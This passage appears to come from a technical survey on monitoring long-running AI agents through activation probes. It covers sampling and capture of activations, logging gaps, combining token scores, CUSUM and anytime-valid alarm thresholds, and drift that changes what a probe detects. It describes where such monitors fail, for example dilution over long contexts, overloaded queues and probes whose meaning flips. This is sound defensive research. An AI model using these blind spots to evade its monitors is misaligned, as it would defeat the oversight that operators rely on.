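The estimated number of tokens is 3.5, and the true number is 4. Duffield and colleagues prove that such estimates are right on average for any group of tokens, including groups that the analyst defines only after the run. *Simple Analysis of Priority Sampling* (Daliri, Freire and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that the variance of the estimated total weight is at most *W*²/(*k* − 1), where *W* is the true total. With *k* = 10,000 slots, the standard error is at most about 1% of the total. The bound covers estimates of weight, so estimates of other quantities can be noisier.

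A token with a weight of zero has no chance of being kept unless every token with a positive weight already has a slot. This is a danger with SAE features, which are zero for most tokens. Adding a small constant to every weight gives each token some chance.

### Saving the lead-up to an alarm

Engineers who monitor large web services also have trouble recording rare events. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that one common tool records a random 0.1% of requests by default, and some services record only 0.001%. Turning on full recording after something has gone wrong misses the events that led to it. The paper's system, Hindsight, works like a car's dashboard camera, which records all the time but saves the footage only after a jolt.

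The capture system writes each token's activations to a ring buffer, overwriting the oldest. When a trigger fires, for example because a probe score crosses a threshold, the system copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps saving activations for a fixed number of tokens. The analyst then has the full activations from before, during and after the event.

The buffer has to be long enough to cover the delay between an alarm and whatever caused it. A 20 GB buffer in host memory holds about 23,000 tokens from all layers of Kimi K2 Thinking. That covers nearly eight minutes of one agent's decoding at 50 tokens a second, but under two seconds of prefill, so prefilling a few long tool results can overwrite everything that led up to the alarm. If 200 agents share the buffer, each has room for only about 115 tokens.

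Saving one layer is much easier. One layer from 200 agents produces 143 MB a second during decoding. In tests, Hindsight recorded over 200 MB a second on each server while slowing web services by less than 3.5%.

A badly chosen trigger can fill the storage. For example, a probe that reacts to every block of code could leave no room for data from one that fires once a week. Hindsight gives each trigger its own rate limit and a share of the capacity. It can also save the most recent requests along with the one that activated the trigger, which would suit an agent whose current request is the latest of hundreds.

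Triggered records contain nothing about events that the trigger failed to detect. They also omit any cause that the buffer has already overwritten, and the analyst can study such a cause only by replay.

Activations saved only when an alarm fires lack a baseline. If a feature is active before 40 of 50 alarms, it may be a warning sign, or it may be active most of the time. The analyst can find out by also saving the activations before random moments and comparing the two sets.

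### Lists of the strongest examples

To find out what an SAE feature represents, analysts usually read the passages where it was most active. A one-pass analysis can collect these exactly. For each feature, it keeps the *k* strongest activations so far, replacing the weakest whenever a stronger one arrives. With 20 examples for each of 163,840 features, and 8 bytes per example to store its position and strength, the lists take 26 MB.

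The lists are accurate but include only each feature's strongest activations. If a feature was active 10,000 times, its top 20 examples are the strongest 0.2%. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a language model describe features from examples. Descriptions based only on the top examples were often concise and fitted those examples, but failed to cover the feature's full range. Sampling evenly from ten bands of activation strength sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be useful.

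The list also depends on the text the model read. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. One neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in text from a question-and-answer website, to dated historical events in Wikipedia, and to characters taking out objects in novels. Across four collections of text, each neuron showed 2.5 patterns on average. Even random directions gave top sentences with a recognisable pattern 82% of the time, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences. A list from one long run about tax law may therefore make many features seem to be about tax law.

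A better record mixes strong and ordinary examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. In a stream, the boundaries between the quarters move as new values arrive. The analyst can avoid this by keeping a reservoir of 100 nonzero activations per feature, which takes 131 MB for the whole dictionary, and sorting them at the end. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests each band of strength separately, so that a feature with a clear meaning only at its strongest activations isn't counted as interpretable at weaker ones.

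Examples where a feature was active don't show where it should have been active but wasn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to each feature's examples and checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the texts and 23 to at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that didn't activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. The analyst therefore also needs tokens where the feature was inactive, which a random reservoir of the whole run provides.

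Each entry should include the token's position so the analyst can look up the full context. When Tian and colleagues cut examples to ten tokens on either side of the active one, many of the features they tested no longer responded.

### What overload removes

An overloaded capture system discards tokens for reasons connected with their content, rather than at random as a sampling rule does. With *Undercurrent*'s default queue of 32 activations, the system always keeps a 30-token answer in full, but it may lose half of the activations from a 5,000-token answer if the probe is too slow. Statistics computed from the remaining activations then overrepresent short answers and either the starts or the ends of long ones, depending on which activations the queue drops.

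When overloaded, DMI-Lib drops the most recently added requests, which creates a different bias. Yu and colleagues chose this rule to keep the requests most likely to finish soon. New requests start with prefill, which produces activations fastest, so a long tool result may both cause the overload and be dropped first.

Suppose a server handles 900 requests in quiet periods, with an average probe score of 0.1, and 100 in busy periods, with an average of 0.5. The true average is 0.14. If overload removes 80 of the busy requests and the other 20 are typical, the measured average falls to 0.109. Counting each of the 20 five times restores it to 0.14, but this correction depends on the 20 being typical. If the server dropped the newest requests, the 20 that remain may be unusually early or short, and the probability that each was kept is unknown.

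Hindsight avoids this uncertainty by using a hash of each request's identifier to decide what to drop. The choice is effectively random but the same on every server, so no request loses only part of its record. An analyst can use the same method to keep or drop whole agent runs, and can then correct an average using the fraction kept in each period.

No weighting can correct for tokens that had no chance of being kept. If a full queue always keeps only the start of a long tool result, an instruction in the middle will be missing every time. Averaging over more runs reduces random error but not this bias. One remedy is to send a small random sample of tokens to storage by a route that bypasses the queue.

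### What to log for each gap

A later reader who finds no suspicious activations in part of a run needs to know whether there were none or the system failed to save them. *Undercurrent* counts the losses in each queue, but a count doesn't show where in the run they occurred. DMI-Lib stores the request and token range with every capture, so a reader can find the gaps by comparing these with the complete list of tokens, but can't tell what caused them. A useful log records the following details for each gap.

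| What to log | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
| Run, request, and first and last missing positions | Which text the gap covers |
| Layers affected | Whether another layer can fill the gap |
| Cause, such as sampling, overload, a cached prefix or a failed capture | Whether the loss may depend on the content |
| Sampling rule, keeping probability and random seed | Whether weighting can correct an average |
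| Numbers of tokens processed, scored and saved | How much of the gap a probe covered |
| Highest score in the gap, and the trigger's threshold | How close the trigger came to firing |

When a cached prefix causes a gap, the entry should also name the earlier request that processed those tokens, because that request's record may contain their activations.

Suppose two runs each have no triggered records between tokens 412,000 and 420,000. In the first, the log shows that the probe scored all 8,000 tokens and that the highest score was 0.2, against a threshold of 0.9. This is evidence that nothing the probe can detect happened there. In the second, the log shows that the queue was full and the probe scored only 32 tokens. Some of the other 7,968 could have triggered a record if they had been scored, so the analyst should replay them before drawing a conclusion.

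## Running probes over a long run and setting alarm thresholds

A trigger that saves activations and an alarm that stops an agent both need a threshold. For short texts, an operator can choose one by trying the probe on examples. A million-token run produces a million probe scores, which the operator has to combine in a small running state. The operator must also decide how high the combined score may go before someone must act, often without knowing how long the run will last.

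### Ways to combine scores

In the table, *s* is a linear probe's score at one token. The score measures how far the activation lies along the probe's direction, and a higher score is stronger evidence of the property of interest.

| Method | Result after *n* tokens | Running state |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of the scores / *n* | The mean and the count |
| Maximum | Highest *s* so far | One number |
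| Exponential moving average (EMA) | Highest *E* so far, where new *E* = α*s* + (1 − α) × old *E* | Two numbers |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest mean of any *w* consecutive scores | The last *w* scores and the highest mean |
| Attention-weighted average | Sum of e^*r* × *v* / sum of e^*r*, where the probe learns a relevance *r* and a value *v* for each token | Two numbers per head |

An alarm on the maximum score goes off as soon as one score crosses the threshold, so it needs only the current activation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls such a probe stateless, and calls a probe stateful if it also uses earlier tokens, as probes with smoothing or attention do. The server has to keep a stateful probe's state for the whole run. If it clears the state after each request, the probe checks a run with 90 tool calls as 90 short, separate pieces.

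The EMA probe comes from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained a linear probe on the mean activation of each text, then applied it one token at a time. They used the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−*s*), to turn each score into a number between 0 and 1, then smoothed the results with α = 0.5. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* smooths the raw scores instead. A single token with a raw score of 20 adds 10 to the raw average but at most 0.5 to the sigmoid version. However, a fixed maximum score can cause problems in a long run. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) describes cases where healthy responses already reach the maximum, which pushes the threshold up to the same value, so almost no token can cross it.

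### Updating an attention probe with constant memory

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* derives a way to update an attention-weighted average as each token arrives, without storing every token's relevance and value. The weights sum to 1, so each new token changes the weights of all earlier ones. But the probe uses the same learned query for every token, so an earlier token's relevance stays fixed and only the total changes.

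Let *A* be the average so far and *Z* the sum of e^*r* so far. When a token with relevance *r* and value *v* arrives,

new *Z* = *Z* + e^*r*

new *A* = (*Z* × *A* + e^*r* × *v*) / new *Z*

Writing β for e^*r* / new *Z*, the new token's share of the total weight, the second line becomes

new *A* = *A* + β × (*v* − *A*)

This is the update for a running mean with β in place of 1/*n*. If all tokens are equally relevant, β equals 1/*n* and the probe computes a plain mean.

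The sum *Z* can overflow, because e^89 is already too large for a 32-bit number. The stable version stores ℓ, the natural logarithm of *Z*:

*m* = the larger of ℓ and *r*

new ℓ = *m* + log(e^(ℓ − *m*) + e^(*r* − *m*))

β = e^(*r* − new ℓ)

These exponents are all zero or negative, so nothing overflows. The table shows the update on three tokens whose weights are in the ratio 1:3:4.

| Token | *r* | *v* | New ℓ | β | New *A* |
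|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −1 | 100 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 101.10 | 5 | 101.39 | 0.75 | −1 + 0.75 × 6 = 3.5 |
| 3 | 101.39 | 1 | 102.08 | 0.5 | 3.5 + 0.5 × (−2.5) = 2.25 |

The direct calculation agrees: (1 × −1 + 3 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 2.25.

Like any running total, ℓ eventually stops growing because of rounding. If ℓ is stored in 32 bits and relevances are around 100, as in the table, this happens after about 260,000 equally relevant tokens. Later tokens then get too much weight. Storing ℓ in 64 bits prevents this.

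### What length does to each method

Suppose that 200 consecutive tokens score +5 in a million-token run where all the others score −1. The mean is −0.999, almost the same as in a run with nothing wrong. An EMA with α = 0.5 passes 4.99 within ten high-scoring tokens, and a ten-token rolling mean reaches 5.

An attention probe can catch or miss a harmful passage in a long text, depending on how much more relevant it scores those tokens than the rest. For the 200 tokens to receive half of the total weight, each needs about 5,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, which takes a relevance score 8.5 higher. In a text of 1,000 tokens, four times the weight is enough, which takes a score only 1.4 higher. A probe can therefore learn to pick out harmful passages well in short texts and still miss them in a long one.

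Methods that take a maximum have the opposite weakness, because a longer text offers more chances for a high score. Suppose token scores in benign text are independent and normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. At a threshold of 3, about 3% of benign 1,000-token texts would trigger an alarm, and so would practically every benign million-token run.

The best method also depends on how the property is spread through the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to recognise conversations that might lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention probes, mean probes and a "softmax" probe, which weights tokens by their own scores, did well. Probes that took the maximum token score, or the maximum of rolling means over 40 tokens, did worse on most of the datasets. McKenzie and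 colleagues think that nearly every token supplies relevant context in this task. Their texts were also short, so dilution could do little harm.

### The long-context test on Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested how well probes trained on short prompts work on very long ones. The probes used activations from one layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The benign long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, and each consisted of an ordinary coding question surrounded by whole code repositories. In the attack prompts, the researchers put a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

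| Classifier | Attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| EMA | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention (the selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

MultiMax replaces the attention-weighted average with each head's highest value. Rolling attention combines these approaches by computing an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and taking the highest. Distant text therefore cannot dilute a harmful passage, and one odd token has less influence than in MultiMax. With ten heads, the windows hold about 200 numbers. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for automatically finding better programs, started from an attention probe and produced a design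 that also takes maxima over the text.

In the MultiMax paper's results, the attention probe flagged no benign long prompts and missed most attacks, as dilution would predict. This contradicts the paper's stated reason for introducing MultiMax, which is that attention probes trigger too often on long contexts.

The EMA's false alarms are partly due to its threshold. The researchers chose each probe's threshold on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. When they counted it fifty times as heavily, the EMA flagged only 4.2% of benign long prompts but missed 4.8% of attacks. Both rates are still worse than rolling attention's at its original threshold. The differences among the best probes are much less certain. Nearly all the miss rates are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a set of 231 attacks. If so, rolling attention missed seven and the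 AlphaEvolve design missed eleven.

The ordinary attention probe learned to handle long prompts when trained on them, but this took 22 times the training resources, as mentioned earlier. The other probes in the table were trained only on short texts.

All of these results are for prompts, with one decision per prompt. The researchers did not test whether a probe can flag a model's own output partway through a run, which is what an operator of a long-running agent needs.

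### Training a probe to score unfinished text

A probe that runs while a model is writing has to score each token before the rest of the exchange exists, but its training labels usually apply to whole exchanges. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, so a probe trained to give every token its exchange's label will learn to raise alarms at harmless openings.

Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by changing how they train the probe. They first average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token doesn't decide the result. For each window, they compute a loss, which is the penalty for disagreeing with the label. They weight each loss by e^(window score / τ) divided by the sum of these terms over all windows in the exchange. τ controls how strongly the highest-scoring windows dominate, and they used τ = 1.

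Suppose an exchange has three windows that score −3, −3 and +3. Their weights are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995. The table compares the resulting loss with a plain average.

| Label of the exchange | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe is correct to give low scores to the opening and a high one once the harm appears. The weighted loss is then close to zero, whereas the plain average penalises the low scores. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm, and the weighted loss penalises it about three times as much as the plain average does. This weighting suits live use, where a single alarm blocks everything that follows.

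During live use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average (EMA), which stores one number instead of 16. An EMA with α of about 0.12 gives past tokens the same average age as a 16-token window. They did not try training with the EMA. In their ablations, combining smoothing with the weighted loss worked better than either alone, but they cut the test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the results don't cover million-token runs.

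During a month of shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The combined system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The probe's threshold can be low enough to catch weak signals because exceeding it only triggers a second check.

A later paper with some of the same authors, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), found that sliding-window probes learn to react to technical words, so they raise alarms at legitimate discussions of biology or chemistry. The weighted loss encourages this because a few high-scoring windows can determine the outcome. He, Sel and colleagues instead train on the average of the eight highest window scores. For benign exchanges only, they also penalise variation among the windows that look suspicious. For live use, they smooth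 the result with α = 0.1.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised the true-positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines. The exchanges on dangerous weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens. On general conversations of about 300 tokens, the gain over the older method was about one point or less on the main measure. The eight-window rule is also weaker than it sounds, because neighbouring windows overlap. One token appears in 16 of them, so a single extreme score could lift all of the top eight.

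### False alarms in a run with no fixed end

If each token has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* tokens is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a probe has a one-in-a-million chance of raising a false alarm on each token, the chance of at least one false alarm over a million tokens is 63%. Reducing that to 1% requires a per-token rate of about one in 100 million. To be 95% confident that a probe is that reliable, an operator would have to run it on about 300 million benign tokens without a single alarm.

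Rates per exchange add up in the same way. If an agent makes 90 calls, each counted as a separate exchange, a flag rate of 0.05% gives a 4.4% chance of at least one flag in the run. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, the chance of at least one escalation is 99.4%. The true figures will differ because calls within a run resemble each other. Even so, an operator who sets a threshold on chats should expect many more alarms per task from agents.

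When an alarm triggers on single scores, correlation between neighbouring tokens reduces the share of runs with a false alarm. If benign tokens cross the threshold in bursts of 20, at the same one-in-a-million rate per token, only about 5% of million-token runs contain a burst.

In a run that never ends, any fixed false-alarm rate above zero eventually leads to a false alarm. An operator can accept this and use CUSUM, which is designed to control the average time between false alarms, or use anytime-valid tests, which are designed to limit the chance of ever having one.

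### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control. It adds up evidence that the scores have changed, but never lets the total fall below zero:

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *s* − *k*)

The alarm goes off when *S* reaches a threshold *h*, which is 8 in the table. The reference value *k* lies between the typical benign score and the typical harmful one, so *S* tends to fall in benign text and rise in harmful text. With typical scores of −1 and +5, the midpoint is *k* = 2.

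| Score | Score − 2 | New *S* |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 9, alarm |

A million benign tokens before the change make no difference, because the total restarts from zero. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) equivalently defines *S* as the largest total over any stretch of text ending at the current token. CUSUM therefore covers every possible starting point while storing one number. It can also detect weak but persistent signals. For example, two hundred tokens that score 2.5 raise *S* to 100, while an EMA never rises above 2.5.

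CUSUM has a precise theory when each token adds a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the score is in harmful text than in benign text. If the scores are independent, the average number of tokens to a false alarm grows roughly as e^*h*, and the delay before a true alarm is about

*h* / average evidence per harmful token

A threshold of *h* = 18.4 gives an average of 100 million tokens between false alarms, or about a 1% chance of one in a million-token run. If each harmful token supplies 0.5 units of evidence, the alarm comes after about 37 tokens. Accepting a false alarm every million tokens on average would reduce the delay to about 28 tokens. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore adds only about nine tokens to the delay, as long as the independence assumption holds.

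In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) found that detectors were much slower than the theoretical limit. They were tested on finding the first made-up claim in 2,700 responses of about 120 tokens each, using 33 features such as text statistics and token probabilities, but no activations. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. The best detector took 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of the responses that contained made-up claims. A plain linear detector took 30.8 tokens. About two-thirds of the improvement over the linear detector came from a better score for each token, and accumulating the scores with CUSUM reduced the delay by only 4.5 tokens.

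Correlation between scores causes more false alarms in CUSUM, because a run of high benign scores adds up just as harmful ones would. In Itkin's clean text, neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94, and raising *h* made false alarms rarer about 22 times more slowly than the formula for independent scores predicts. With the study's figures and one false alarm per million tokens, the delay formula gives 18 tokens if scores are independent and about 380 after correcting for correlation. The correction was far too pessimistic at one false alarm per 100 tokens, where it predicted a delay of 126 tokens and the actual delay was 11.5. Nobody seems to have measured whether 18 or 380 is closer to the real delay in long runs, so an operator should choose *h* from the alarms on real benign runs and not from the formula.

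### Anytime-valid tests

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the run lasts and whenever the operator looks. It works like a series of bets. The operator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each token. In benign text, given everything that came before, the factor must average at most 1, so no betting strategy can expect to make money. Ville's inequality then says

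chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

Here α is the permitted chance of a false alarm and is unrelated to the EMA's α. If that chance is 1%, the alarm threshold is 100.

Suppose a probe's score is high for 10% of benign tokens and 50% of harmful ones. The stake is multiplied by 0.5/0.1 = 5 after a high score and by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 after a low one. In benign text this factor averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 1, as required. If the stake starts at 1, the scores high, high, low, high, high take it to 5, 25, 13.9, 69 and 347, and the last score raises an alarm.

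In this simple form, the test is almost useless for detecting a problem that starts late. In benign text, the stake shrinks by about 31% per token on a typical path. After 800,000 benign tokens, it would take about 576,000 harmful tokens to recover. Restarting the stake at 1 whenever it falls too low, as CUSUM does, would fix the delay, but the guarantee would no longer hold. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026), which monitors generated text for loops and confusion, uses such a reset and states that its false alarms therefore have to be measured.

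The operator can keep the guarantee by dividing the initial stake among all possible starting points. Token *n* gets a share of 1 / (*n* × (*n* + 1)), and these shares add up to 1 over an endless run. The update is

new stake = factor × (old stake + share)

Money set aside for later tokens cannot be lost on earlier ones, and the total is still a fair bet on benign text, so Ville's inequality applies. The monitor stores only the current stake and the token count between tokens. A problem that starts at token 800,000 would now trigger an alarm after about 62 tokens.

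Correlated scores undermine the guarantee. If a high benign score gives the next score a 60% chance of being high too, the average factor after a high score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.56 = 3.2, and the stake can grow quickly even when nothing is wrong. The test is valid again if the operator calculates each factor from probabilities conditional on the earlier scores, but this requires an accurate model of how each benign score depends on earlier ones. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has the same problem with overlapping text windows and does not claim that its factors average at most 1.

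When the conditions do hold, the threshold of 1/α may be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a tester who commits to a maximum run length can sometimes use a lower threshold, but the limit on false alarms may no longer hold past that length. This could suit a run confined to one context window, but not a persistent agent.

### Setting the threshold from whole runs

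A more practical way to handle correlation is to treat each run as a single example. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents when a separate verifier model scores each action. It aims to stop runs that will fail without stopping ones that would succeed. The procedure works for any statistic, including an EMA or a CUSUM total from a probe.

1. Collect runs in which nothing went wrong.
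2. Compute the statistic at every step, and record its highest value in each run.
3. Sort these maxima and choose one of the highest as the threshold, using the binomial distribution to allow for the limited number of runs.

The scores within a run can depend on each other in any way, because only each run's maximum score is used. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of benign runs will cause an alarm, the operator needs at least 299 benign runs. With exactly 299, the threshold is the highest maximum among them. If each run has a million tokens, the total is 299 million, almost the same as the 300 million needed when tokens are independent.

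The guarantee assumes that future runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, including their length. If an operator calibrates on 100,000-token runs and then monitors runs ten times as long, the false-alarm rate could rise from 1% to about 10%. The threshold would also become invalid if the agent started doing a different kind of work or if the meaning of the probe's direction changed.

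Sadhuka and colleagues also use the calibration runs to learn a log-likelihood ratio from the sequence of scores. Across six datasets and three agents, their method controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than a threshold on the raw verifier scores.

### Use on activations and the cost of delay

Researchers have applied CUSUM to activations, but mostly at a coarser scale than single tokens. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes one activation vector per conversation turn from layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, reduces it to 69 numbers, turns these into a risk score, and adds up the scores with CUSUM. When the total is ambiguous, a small model that simulates the next few turns can raise the alarm earlier. On three sets of conversations, the full system warned on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied with a harmful request, with false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0%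 of benign conversations.

Yan and colleagues set the reference value *k* to the average benign score, which would need to change for longer runs. The standard version uses a point between the benign and harmful scores. With their setting, the total has no tendency to fall during benign conversations, and it grows from zero roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of turns. Conversations in one of their datasets average about nine turns, too few for this to matter much. Over thousands of turns, it would make a false alarm almost certain, and raising the threshold would help far less than it does in the standard version.

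Researchers have been slower to adopt anytime-valid tests. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) applies one token by token to find watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in generated text, and *E-valuator* uses the same theory for verifier scores. No published work seems to have tested either CUSUM or an anytime-valid method on token-level activations over a million-token run.

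An operator who tries an exponential moving average (EMA) should measure its delay as well as its accuracy. Suppose harmful tokens score +5, benign ones score −1, and the alarm threshold is 3. The alarm comes after 2 harmful tokens with α = 0.5, after 11 with α = 0.1 and after 110 with α = 0.01, though the smallest α smooths out far more noise. At 50 tokens a second, 110 tokens take 2.2 seconds, and an agent could write and send a destructive command in less than half that time. An asynchronous probe adds any time spent waiting in its queue.

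A probe with a good score on a test set may still raise alarms that aren't worth acting on. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites one study to argue that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content at all, and another in which intervening on the advice of a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could make agents succeed less often. Before letting a probe stop anything, an operator can test for this by recording its alarms on real runs without acting on them, then checking what each one would have interrupted.

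## Handling drift and contexts that are cut or summarised

An operator who sets an alarm threshold assumes that a probe score means the same at token 900,000 as at token 1,000. Suppose a probe's scores average −1 over the first thousand tokens of a run and 0 near the end. The rise could have several causes. Activations may differ late in any context, regardless of the text. The run may have moved to another subject, or the model may have taken on another role. Or the probe's direction may no longer encode the property the analyst trained it to detect.

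The remedy for drift depends on its cause. A baseline from late positions in other runs corrects for position, and a baseline from similar text corrects for a new subject. If the probe's direction has changed meaning, no baseline helps, and the analyst has to retrain the probe or stop using it.

### Position in the context

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how activations change with position in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the activations at one position in many different texts, scaled each to length 1, and compared every pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then estimated how many directions the activations use:

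number of directions ≈ 1 / average squared cosine similarity

If activations are spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions, two chosen at random will share a direction one time in 50, so the average is 1/50 and the estimate is 50. If they all point the same way, the estimate is 1.

The estimate rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant when the positions were shuffled within each text. A sketch or covariance matrix from the first thousand tokens may therefore miss directions that ordinary text uses later, and a detector for activations outside the usual directions could raise false alarms increasingly often. The similarity between a token and those 5 to 20 places before it also varied with position, so an effective sample size calculated at the start of a run may be wrong later.

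Much of each activation repeats its recent context. A weighted sum of the preceding 500 activations could reproduce up to 80% of the variance at the next position. Some of this match doesn't depend on the particular context, because the weights are fitted to the target activation itself. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, 500 random directions would capture about 22% of variance spread evenly across all directions.

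Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each activation in two:

activation = part predictable from the context + new part

An attention layer predicts part of each activation from earlier activations, and an SAE describes the remaining, new part. On stories, web text and code, the predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction's length but explained 11–17% of the variance, compared with 64–66% for the new part. The predictable part changes slowly. Its similarity to the slow component of the activations was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for the new part and 0.35–0.37 for ordinary SAEs.

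With this split, an analyst could follow the context and individual events separately. But the attention layer needs the earlier activations, so its memory grows with the run. A slow moving average could replace the predictable part and use less memory, although it cannot pick out one relevant passage from long ago. It is also unclear whether dimensionality keeps growing up to a million tokens.

### A change of subject or role

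*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a model's activations along one direction through whole conversations. The activations lie at one end when the model answers as the usual assistant, and at the other when it plays characters such as a hermit or a ghost. Other language models played the users in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The activations stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing. In all three models tested, they moved far towards the other end during therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

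The latest user message predicted the next response's position on the axis with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.53 to 0.77, but it hardly predicted the change from the previous response (R² of 0.10). The position therefore depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. A coding agent's position could shift a long way in one turn if its user began to describe a personal crisis, and shift back when the work resumed.

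In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found a smaller but more general change. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models and tracked the scores through 100 ten-turn conversations per model. Scores changed significantly between the first and tenth turns in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and probe. On average, wellbeing, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations, and impulsivity rose by 0.64. Much of the change seems to come between the first and second turns, which makes the first response a poor baseline.

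The probes' average scores drifted over the conversations, but later in the conversations a higher score still indicated, for example, happier text. Martorell and Bianchi tested this by having the models rewrite responses to sound as happy or as sad as possible, or the equivalent for the other probes, then removing that instruction and scoring the new text. The happier version, or its equivalent, scored higher in all 32 combinations, significantly so in 31, and typically by several standard deviations.

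Evidence from much longer runs comes from text rather than activations. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real agent sessions, mostly coding work. At intervals they copied each session, asked the copy a question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and had another model rate from 0 to 3 how assistant-like the answer was. They compared each rating with one given after meaningless filler of the same length, which removes the effect of length alone.

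The difference was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect, so the difference did not depend on a session's exact history. Its size is uncertain, because the averages from five rating models differed, even in whether they were positive or negative. Still, the pattern is evidence against a slow build-up and suggests taking a baseline after the agent has settled into its work.

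### A change in what a direction encodes

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe for factuality on Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and read the activation at the answer. Their main measure was a margin:

margin = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

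A positive margin means the probe ranks the two answers correctly. The probe's training data also included the same questions after a prompt declaring "opposite day", which made the model give wrong answers. This was meant to keep the probe from learning only which answer the model would give.

They then replayed conversations in which the model discusses its own consciousness or makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's own subject, so the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 99% to 95% on general facts after either conversation, and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras.

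The change can reverse quickly. In a script where two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin flipped back and forth as the model switched sides. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations, and a 4-billion-parameter version of the model changed little. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, but are wary of calling this a change of belief.

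On that reading, the direction may always have encoded "true according to the current role", which can't be told apart from "true" in ordinary short texts. Whether or not that reading is correct, an operator using the direction as a lie detector would miss the false statements. Interventions can fail in the same way. Adding a similar direction to the activations pushed the model towards "yes" in an empty context but towards "no" after the chakras conversation, though the effect did not reverse after the conversation about consciousness.

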